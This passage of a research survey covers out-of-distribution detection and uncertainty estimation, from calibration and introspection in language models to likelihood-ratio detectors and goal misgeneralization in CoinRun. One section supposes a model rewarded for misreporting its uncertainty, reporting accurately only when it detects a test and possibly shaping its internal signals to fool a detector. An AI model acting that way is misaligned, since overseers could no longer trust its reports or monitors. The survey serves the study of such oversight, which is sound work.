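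| | Predicted | Actual | Predicted (harder) | Actual (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction (better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder task, but its estimate didn't change. Pair prediction was nearly exact on both.

The second answer has to come from outside the model and be independent of the first. If a developer mistakenly records each toss of a fair coin twice, the copies always match, and V rises to 1/4, its maximum for a coin. V would then indicate that the model has learned nothing about the coin, even though its predicted odds are exactly right. A second answer is also often unavailable, because many datasets have only one answer per input and ordinary text has only one continuation.

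The guarantees also apply only to inputs from the training source, so premise 2 still applies to pair prediction. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make statements about the digits of π. They calculated a related confidence score, p(*y*) / p(*y* again | *y* first), which can't exceed 1 if the model is calibrated. The score usually worked well, but in rare cases it reached about 10,000 or more, mostly when the model generated a malformed answer unlike its training data.

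### Stated confidence in language models

Researchers can often check whether an answer is right, so they can use a proper scoring rule to train a language model to state its confidence accurately. Standard training doesn't do this. Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, but applies it to next-token predictions rather than stated confidence. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers leaves stated confidence unsupervised, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

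*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Its main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap is 0.3.

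The models' average calibration error, measured from the probabilities they assigned to the four options, rose from 0.06 before post-training to 0.22 after it, in the usual chat format, while accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points. Most of the increase in calibration error also appeared without the chat format, so post-training itself was the main cause.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each option as a percentage. The average error was 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 after it. These figures look worse partly because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that always claimed 100% would have an error of 0.75. The post-trained models were not far from that, which means they were expressing high confidence in many wrong answers.

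The models' confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. On average, they stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as their own response instead of the user's. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. The researchers had inserted the answers, so the models had no private information about the ones presented as their own. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining, but the effect suggests that stated confidence partly reflects the format of the conversation.

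A language model can contain better information about its accuracy than it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the models' activations that gave a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy. Stated confidence followed a different direction, and the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced a substantial share of stated overconfidence to a small group of components that don't respond to whether the answer is correct. These findings complicate premise 1, because the answer and the stated confidence can come from partly separate computations. But this separation made the report worse by leaving out information that the model had.

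Training can recover some of this information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors, after which most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence. The paper argues that the signal was already present and that training improved how the model expressed it. However, *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with their self-descriptions, notes that calibration, unlike its other examples, needs an external source of truth to compute the right target.

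Even perfect calibration on exam questions wouldn't show that a model can recognise an unfamiliar input. A model's stated confidence is about whether its answer is right, and it could be rightly confident about an easy question in an unusual format. The section "A side-by-side test on language-model failures" covers a score from asking a model how uncertain it is about a conversation.

### Whether models can report their internal states

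A language model could in principle report its surprise directly, without estimating whether its answer is right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, came close to testing this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, with only one being grammatical. The researchers compared two measures for each pair:

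- the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences, which shows how much more one surprised it than the other
- the model's preference when a prompt asked which was the better English sentence, or whether each was acceptable.

Both measures usually picked the grammatical sentence but often disagreed about the harder cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

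Song and colleagues found no evidence that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one with the same design but a different random seed. A model's answers therefore seem to reflect general knowledge of English that similar models share, rather than special access to its own probabilities. The prompts asked about grammar and likely next words, though, and a model asked explicitly about its own surprise might do better.

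A test of another internal quantity, temperature, had a similar result. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature used to generate sentences, some their own and some written by other models. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

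Other experiments have been more favourable to self-reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported one and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, often reporting the injection before they had written anything that could have revealed it.

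*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that Lindsey's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. As with classifier confidence, a positive report was therefore informative, but a negative report was weak evidence that there had been no injection, because the models missed most injections. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the effect in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* adds that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. These findings weaken claims about self-knowledge, but OOD detection may need only a general sense that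 something is odd. The main doubt is whether an unfamiliar document produces as strong a signal as an injected pattern.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how much of the information inside a model reaches its answer. They showed the language model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

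| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was easy to read from the activations, but the model didn't use it in its answer. The released model reported it well, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered a later layer instead. Even a network with random weights contained some of this information, and the probe reached 37.2% on it. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that success on this task may not reflect a general ability to inspect internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes from the wider evidence that special access to internal states is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

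### If a model has an incentive to misreport

Nothing in the experiments so far suggests that models misreport their uncertainty strategically. The argument below is about what would change if they did, and none of these studies tests it.

Training can reward a model for overstating its confidence. In a simple case, a model states a confidence *r*, and its true chance of being right is *p*. Training penalises the squared error of *r* but adds a bonus of *b* × *r*, because raters like confident answers. The model then does best with *r* = *p* + *b*/2. If *b* = 0.2, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by claiming 70%. Some evidence supports this kind of incentive. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

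Developers can correct a bias in a model's stated confidence if it is the same everywhere, by comparing stated confidence with actual results on labelled examples and subtracting the difference. The bias is harder to correct when the incentive behind it depends on the content of the output. Suppose outputs with high reported uncertainty go to a reviewer who rejects the bad ones, and training rewards outputs that get through. Reporting low uncertainty then increases the reward most when the output is bad. If the model can also distinguish tests from real use, its reports could be accurate whenever developers check them and misleading otherwise.

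Scores that developers compute themselves, such as perplexity, should be harder to manipulate than a number the model reports, but a model may still be able to influence them. Lindsey found that models could strengthen or weaken their internal representation of a concept when a prompt told them to think about it or not to, or offered a reward for thinking about it. He did not test whether a model could use this ability to fool a detector. Developers could also compare the model's surprise with a larger model's (see "Checking against something outside the model"), but this would help only if the larger model didn't share the incentive.

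### Familiarity from the weights alone

The LessWrong post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* makes a much more optimistic claim, that a model's weights are enough to show which inputs are familiar, without any training data or labels. Its method has four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and record the activations at a middle layer.
2. Change the input slightly and record the activations again.
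3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations.
4. Treat the input as more out-of-distribution the less the similarity falls.

One proposed explanation is that a network discards information it doesn't need. For example, inputs that differ only in the negative numbers reaching a ReLU become identical after it. Training should preserve fine distinctions among the inputs the network has to tell apart and map other inputs closer together. A small change should then have less effect on an unfamiliar input. If this is right, the weights reflect which inputs the network learned to distinguish, and the model's report of its own surprise needs no correction on unfamiliar inputs.

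The evidence in the post is thin. One commenter noted that it showed results for only four images, in a comparison of photographs with versions that someone had drawn on. The commenter added that one of the differences didn't look large. The author replied that another user had replicated the method in language models, and invited readers to run the code on their own images.

The same commenter raised a more basic objection, that a model could reasonably be more sensitive to some familiar inputs than to others. The cat-dog classifier, for example, learns in training to ignore the background, so small changes to the background of a familiar photograph should barely affect its activations. The method would then mistake this learned insensitivity for a sign that the photograph is unfamiliar.

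Other commenters pointed to existing alternatives. One said the method resembles gradient-based detectors, which measure how much a model's weights would have to change to represent an input properly. The author answered that those detectors need labels and the model's loss function, while this method needs less compute and works on any part of a network. Another commenter suggested training an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the training set and measuring the reconstruction error. That would require training data, and the method's main attraction is that it needs none.

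EleutherAI, a research group, tested a related measure called local volume, which is how far a model's weights can move in random directions before its behaviour changes by a set amount. The researchers thought anomalous behaviour might be more fragile, so they treated data points with small volumes as anomalous. The average AUROC across eight datasets was 0.380, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.620, but the researchers had predicted the opposite direction.

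A second version compared each data point's response to the changes with that of trusted data. Its AUROC averaged 0.572 across ten datasets, while the best activation-based method scored 0.762, also on ten. EleutherAI concluded that local volume wasn't competitive and had no plans to pursue it further.

This result weakens the general case for measuring familiarity through sensitivity, but it doesn't refute the LessWrong post, because EleutherAI changed the weights and the post's method changes the input. The choice of what to change can matter a great deal. In a separate test on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, EleutherAI could distinguish them from normal models much better with random changes to activations than with random changes to weights. A fair test of the post's method would need many familiar and foreign inputs, including familiar ones to which the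 model has learned to be insensitive. Even if the method ranks inputs correctly, developers would still need a sample of familiar inputs to set the threshold.

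## Checking against something outside the model

A model's loss on an input indicates how improbable the input is under the training source. Whether the input came from another source also depends on how probable it would be under that source, which the loss doesn't measure. Developers have to get this information from outside the model, for example from a second model, a file compressor or a set of labelled outliers.

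### The odds that an input is foreign

Let π be the share of incoming inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | *x*) / P(in | *x*) = π/(1 − π) × p(*x* | OOD) / p(*x* | in),

where "in" means in-distribution. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log p(*x* | OOD) − log p(*x* | in).

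The last term, including its minus sign, is the loss of a perfect model of the training source. A high loss is therefore evidence of a foreign input only if the input is more probable under foreign sources than under the training source. If one input in a thousand is foreign, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 (a log ratio of 6.9 nats) before an input is more likely than not to be foreign.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the two bell curves from the first section, where familiar values are centred at 0 and foreign values at 2. The log likelihood ratio is 2*x* − 2, so the best detector flags large values of *x*. A perfect model of the familiar values has a high loss far from 0 in both directions, so it also flags −3, which is nearly 3,000 times as probable under the familiar curve as under the foreign one. Its loss has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the likelihood ratio.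 Moving the model's centre far to the left would raise its AUROC towards 0.92, but the model would then fit the familiar data very badly.

The likelihood ratio also solves the encoding problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised. Re-encoding an input divides both densities by the same amount, so the ratio doesn't change. In the earlier cube example, the familiar factory's edge lengths had density *s*/4. Suppose a second factory makes all edge lengths between 1 and 3 cm equally often, with density 1/2. The ratio of the second density to the first is 2 for the smallest cube and 2/3 for the largest. Recording volumes instead divides both densities by 3 for the smallest cube and by 27 for the largest, so the ratios are still 2 and 2/3.

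### Two texts with the same loss

Nobody knows p(*x* | OOD) for future inputs, so developers use a reference model in its place. Suppose a language model has a loss of 4 nats per token on each of two 100-token texts.

| | Model's loss per token | Reference's loss per token | Log ratio over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of phone numbers | 4 | 4.1 | −10 |
| Legal contract | 4 | 2 | 200 |

The phone numbers and the contract both have a perplexity of about 55, so a perplexity threshold can't separate them. The phone numbers are just hard to predict, and the reference model does slightly worse on them than the model does. The reference model has trained on contracts and predicts this one fairly well, so the high loss on the contract reflects something the model hasn't learned.

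The average score has a simple form. Since expected loss is entropy plus divergence, the entropy of the source *q* cancels. For a model *p* and a reference *r*, the expected difference per input is

KL(*q*‖*p*) − KL(*q*‖*r*).

Comparing the model's loss with a reference's removes the entropy problem that gave house numbers a lower loss than the training photographs. But the score then measures how much better the reference fits the incoming source than the model does, so the detector misses sources that both fit equally badly, and the foreign inputs it can find depend on the choice of reference.

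### Correcting for how predictable an input is

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu et al., 2019) treats each input as a combination of background shared by many sources and content specific to the training source. In a picture of clothing, the black area around the garment is background. If the two parts are independent, p(*x*) is the product of their probabilities, and an easily predicted background can dominate the loss.

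The reference is a background model, which has the same design as the main model but trains on copies of the training data with some values, usually 10 to 20%, replaced at random. This destroys most of the specific content but leaves general statistics, such as the share of black pixels, largely intact. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio, and only the specific content affects the score.

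The loss of a PixelCNN++ model trained on FashionMNIST detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 0.089. The model's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. Dividing the model's likelihood by the background model's likelihood raised the AUROC to 0.994. The same method raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.930 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

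The improvement was smaller on the problem that motivated the method, recognising DNA from unknown bacteria. Ren and colleagues trained a model on 250-letter sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, strongly affected the loss. The background model largely removed this effect, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. New classes were easier to detect if they were genetically further from the training classes.

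Using corrupted training data as the reference assumes that OOD inputs resemble corrupted training data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the method as a comparison with a substitute OOD source. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods that use corrupted inputs as outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. Developers also have to choose how much to corrupt the data. Ren and colleagues chose the amount by testing on other OOD data, such as pictures of letters when the final test used digits, though they report that simulated OOD data can also work.

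A file compressor needs no such tuning. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, compress each image without losing information and use the size of the file as a measure of complexity. Their score is

S(*x*) = −log₂ p(*x*) − L(*x*),

where both the model's loss and the compressed size L are in bits per dimension. If a compressor stores an image in 5,000 bits, it implicitly gives that image a probability of 2^−5,000. The score is therefore a log likelihood ratio in which the compressor is the reference.

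For models trained on CIFAR-10, compressed size and loss were correlated above 0.9 across the test datasets, so compressed size alone would have been about as good a detector as the loss. The table shows the AUROC before and after the correction.

| Test images | Glow, loss | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, loss | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
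| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

With PixelCNN++, the compressor did as well on house numbers as the trained background model did. It did much worse on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain everyday photographs of other categories. A compressor can correct for a picture's complexity, but it has no information about what the picture shows.

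The last row suggests that even the modest figures for Glow are too high. Serrà and colleagues compared the test images with the model's training images. New images from the same source should score 0.5 on that comparison but scored 0.618, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may come from the images being new to the model, not from their different categories.

### Comparing two language models

The obvious reference for a fine-tuned language model is the pretrained model it started from. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the likelihood ratio between the two. The pretrained model was trained on a huge variety of text, so it can represent out-of-distribution text, while the fine-tuned model represents the specialised data. They use the ratio to detect questions outside the scope of a question-answering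 system. Both models are often available online, so the method requires no further training.

This ratio measures unfamiliarity relative to the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model might have a loss of 3 nats per token on the earlier Swahili sentence and the fine-tuned one a loss of 5, so the ratio would flag it. But if the sentence were in a language that neither model had learned, both might have a loss of 8, and the ratio would not flag it. A developer could catch that case by also checking the pretrained model's loss.

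The ideal score for detecting AI-written text is the ratio p(*x* | AI) / p(*x* | human). Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, points out that a detector based on perplexity alone approximates the numerator and ignores the denominator, so it flags any text that is easy to predict, including careful, formal human writing. Smirnov found a similar bias in detectors trained on labelled examples, one of which flagged 56% of formal essays at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms.

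Smirnov then restored the denominator in steps. With perplexity alone, a formal human text looked more machine-like than an informal one in 78% of comparisons. With the denominator fully restored, this fell to 51%, close to chance. In a second test, Smirnov fine-tuned a small language model on human writing and used it for the denominator. With the best-performing weighting, this raised the AUROC for separating AI text from New York Times articles from 0.838 to 0.992.

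Predictability causes the false flags on formal writing, but it also helps the detector recognize text from AI models it never trained on. According to Smirnov, restoring the denominator weakens that ability. The denominator is a reference for human writing, so it makes the detector fairer to formal writers, but it doesn't provide information about how an unfamiliar AI model writes.

A second language model can also help to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Pair prediction did this with a second answer to each input, which ordinary text doesn't have. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a larger model as a substitute for the truth:

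1. Find a token that a small model is uncertain about.
2. Give the same text to a much larger model.
3. If the larger model's prediction has an entropy near zero, treat the small model's uncertainty as epistemic.
4. If the larger model is also uncertain, treat it as approximately aleatoric.

For example, a small model might be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in". A larger model that has learned the answer would give nearly all its probability to "Sweden". The phrase "Vänern is" has many reasonable continuations, so both models should spread their probability across them. In Wikipedia articles, the tokens that only the small model was uncertain about were often dates, people's names and technical terms.

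Running the larger model on every text takes a lot of compute, so Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the larger model's certainty from the small model's activations. With the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on new Wikipedia articles. The same probes scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code.

The small model's entropy is correlated with the larger model's, which could have made the task trivial. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model's entropy fell in a narrow range. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, since some tokens, such as full stops, usually lead to uncertain predictions. However, they made the task easier by leaving out tokens for which the larger model's entropy was in between.

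These results qualify the case against self-reports. The small model's activations contained information about what kind of uncertainty it had, but training probes to extract that information required labels from a larger model.

The larger model is also an imperfect substitute for the truth. Models in the LLaMA family share their training data, so if that data lacks a subject, both models will probably be uncertain and the method will count the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the larger model has memorised a passage, it will be certain about words that nobody could have predicted, and the small model's reasonable uncertainty will look epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues avoided the memorisation problem by testing on text that neither model had trained on. Low entropy also doesn't show that the larger model is right.

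### Distance from the training features

Another reference is the training set itself. Developers can store statistics about a classifier's features on the training images, then measure how far a new image's features lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance scales this distance by how much the features normally vary. If *f* is the new image's feature vector, μ_c the average for class *c* and Σ the covariance matrix (which records how the features vary together), the squared distance is

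*d*² = min over *c* of (*f* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ_c).

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the class average on the first feature is one standard deviation away, while an image 2 units from it on the second is four standard deviations away. Both images are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the Mahalanobis distance is four times as large for the second.

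This distance still gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Up to constants, the squared distance is twice the loss of a model that represents each class by a bell curve in feature space. Li and colleagues tested such a model on ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened its fit to the familiar data by gradually replacing the measured covariance matrix with one that ignores how the features vary. The model's OOD detection steadily improved as its fit got worse.

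They identify two reasons why feature distances fail. The first is that out-of-distribution images can have the same features as in-distribution ones. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features labelled as familiar or foreign, which a real detector wouldn't have. They call the classifier's shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible error". On ImageNet-OOD, it was still over 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. But a detector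 without labelled foreign images would be unlikely to do as well.

The second reason is that most features may not distinguish a particular foreign source from familiar images. Suppose foreign images differ from familiar ones by four standard deviations on a single feature. Distance on that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. If the detector adds 99 independent features on which the two groups don't differ, their random variation obscures much of the difference, and the AUROC falls to about 0.77.

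Li and colleagues found this effect in four ImageNet classifiers. Restricting the distance to the most useful directions in feature space improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required foreign images, and the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

Ren and colleagues also found that the distance's performance varied widely with the data. Its AUROC was 0.942 for detecting digits with a clothing classifier, but only 0.525 for detecting new bacteria. They suggest this is because digits and clothes are quite distinct, while the new bacteria belong to the same branches of the family tree as the familiar ones.

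### Scoring the input together with the answer

An external check can also include the model's answer. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, developed such a check for scientific models that predict quantities like the flow of a fluid. They train a separate diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. When the scientific model makes a prediction *ŷ* for a new input *x*, the diffusion model estimates the joint probability of the pair. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

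log p(*x*, *ŷ*) = log p(*x*) + log p(*ŷ* | *x*).

The first part is low for an unusual input, and the second is low for an answer that doesn't fit the input. A prediction counts as out-of-distribution if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a small sample of training data.

The second part made a large difference in a test on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Raonic and colleagues trained a model on several kinds of flow and tested it on others. The probability of the input alone did not correlate with the size of the prediction error. One dataset from outside the training data had the highest input probabilities, although the model's errors on it were large. The joint score had an AUROC of 0.992 for detecting large errors.

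The joint score had an average AUROC of 0.945 across five tasks, with a low of 0.808 for outlining tumours in brain scans. The same diffusion model worked with several designs of scientific model for the wave equation, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the quirks of one network.

These AUROCs measure how well the score detects errors rather than foreign inputs, and detecting errors is what Guérin and colleagues wanted monitors to do. The method doesn't include the likelihood ratio from the odds argument, because the diffusion model learns only from familiar pairs. It adds a check of the answer by a model that didn't produce it. A wrong answer that looks plausible for its input could still pass, because the diffusion model has no access to the correct one.

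### Training on labelled outliers

Developers who have examples of foreign inputs can estimate the likelihood ratio directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) argues that this doesn't require a generative model of either the familiar or the foreign inputs. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of both and gives a new input a 0.9 probability of being foreign, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that several methods for unlabelled data would, with perfect training, rank inputs the same way as such a classifier.

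The equivalence can fail badly in practice. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish clothing pictures from corrupted copies, the same data they used for their two generative models. Its AUROC for detecting digits was 0.455, against 0.994 for the generative models' likelihood ratio. Digits resemble neither the pictures nor the corrupted copies, so the classifier's training did little to determine its output on them. Ren and colleagues suggest it had learned features for spotting the corruption, which didn't help it recognise other out-of-distribution inputs.

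Outlier Exposure instead trains the original classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers. Its loss is

L = (average loss on familiar inputs) + α × (average loss on outliers, with equal probability for every class as the target).

For the cat-dog classifier, the second term would reward a prediction of 0.5 for each class on a photograph of a bird. The weight α controls how much this term counts relative to labelling cats and dogs correctly.

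Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of other categories as outliers. The training improved detection on most datasets of new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also made the classifier less accurate, by more than 10% under covariate shift. The classifier had learned to be uncertain about many kinds of unusual images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

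Developers could also add a class for "anything else". In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Labelled outliers provide a numerator for the likelihood ratio only for foreign inputs similar to those the developer collected.

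### When detection can be learned from familiar data alone

All of these methods assume something about foreign inputs, whether through a reference model or through examples. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied which assumptions would let a detector learn from familiar data alone. They used PAC learning, a framework for analyzing whether enough data will probably bring an algorithm close to the best possible result. They proved several impossibility theorems, but note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

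Perfect detection is impossible if the two sources can produce the same inputs, as with the overlapping bell curves. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even a complete lack of overlap isn't enough. Suppose inputs are numbers and the training set contains 0.2 and 0.3. Without further assumptions, 0.25 could be either familiar or foreign. A larger training set would narrow the gaps between examples, but foreign inputs could still lie in those that remain.

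Detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

The number of examples this takes depends on the size of that region. If the region can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number is enough for every case, and Garov and Chaudhuri call detection "non-uniformly" learnable. If its size has a known limit, a single number works for every case, and they call detection uniformly learnable. They proved similar results for sources that don't overlap when either the familiar or the foreign density is sufficiently smooth.

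They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Under a technical condition, no fixed number of examples is enough if, as far as the developer knows, arbitrarily large sets of inputs could be divided into familiar and foreign in any way.

Even the positive results can require an impractical amount of data. If the familiar region is a box 10τ long on each side, dividing it into cells of side τ gives 10 cells in one dimension but 10^3,072 for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have properties that the worst cases lack, such as a clear separation in the features of a suitably trained network. A network doesn't always provide this separation, as with the dogs that shared their features with cats. The developer also has to know τ in advance, and can't learn from familiar examples alone how close the nearest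 foreign input will be.

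## Misbehaviour without surprise

Premise 5 in the first section was that a model's errors and bad behaviour fall mostly on unfamiliar inputs. Even if that is true, a detector based on the model's own signals works only if the model is also uncertain when it behaves badly. One hope is that a model too far from its training data to be aligned (to pursue what its developers want) will also be too confused to act competently, so its failures will be clumsy and probably easy to notice.

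### Whether a misaligned model would also be incompetent

A LessWrong question, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, calls this hope the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". It concerns an agent whose loss function rewards the right things. The conjecture is that in any situation too unfamiliar for the agent to be aligned, it won't act intelligently either. The question bases this on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano:

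1. A malign failure, in which a model does something actively bad, requires intelligence.
2. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part is active in training.
3. A malign failure must therefore use parts that were active in training, under new conditions that make them behave badly.

The conjecture goes further than this argument because it rules out competent parts producing bad behaviour in a new situation, which step 3 allows. The questioner saw a possible gap here, since a situation can be unfamiliar to the agent as a whole but familiar to each of its components. For example, an agent fighting in an army might defect to another army and keep its fighting skills.

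One commenter rejected the conjecture outright. They agreed that a model's internal mechanisms work the same way in deployment as in training, but not that the model keeps pursuing the same goal. Another argued that a model relies on many abstractions, and those its alignment depends on may fail before those its capabilities depend on.

A third commenter proposed compressing each input with an autoencoder trained on familiar data and shutting the agent down if an input compresses badly. If a factory robot opened an emergency exit, the daylight and open sky would compress badly and the robot would stop. Someone replied with the example of a new machine on the factory floor that has some AI of its own. The robot has never worked with another AI, but the machine might look ordinary enough to compress well. The third commenter then suggested also tracking how badly the robot predicts its next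 observations. That would catch a machine that moves unexpectedly, but it would miss cases where the robot responds badly to movements it predicted.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to the conjecture in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

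Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent can no longer do anything sensible, which they illustrate by changing the contrast of the images it receives. The conjecture predicts only capability failures.

The agent's success rate partly hid the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better just because it was good at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent reached the end and kept jumping there, with the coin behind it.

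Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model is trained on labels that are always right to predict whether code is correct. The model could learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both strategies are optimal in training, but they give different predictions on code designed to fool the engineer.

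Training several agents and comparing them would probably not have helped either. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour with several random seeds, so an ensemble of these agents would mostly agree on running past the coin.

Training on more varied levels greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of them had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for useful variety. An adversary repeatedly chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which favours levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

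These remedies change the training data, but developers still need to know which goals their data fail to separate. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether developers can predict an agent's behaviour from its training. It tests more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 out-of-distribution environments, and notes that little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes the final behaviour.

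### What the agent's own signals could reveal

The CoinRun agent doesn't predict images, so it has no prediction loss that would rise when the coin is in the wrong place. Developers could train a separate model to predict the images, but a misplaced coin covers so few pixels that it would barely raise that model's average loss, just as a short, strange instruction barely raises the perplexity of a long text.

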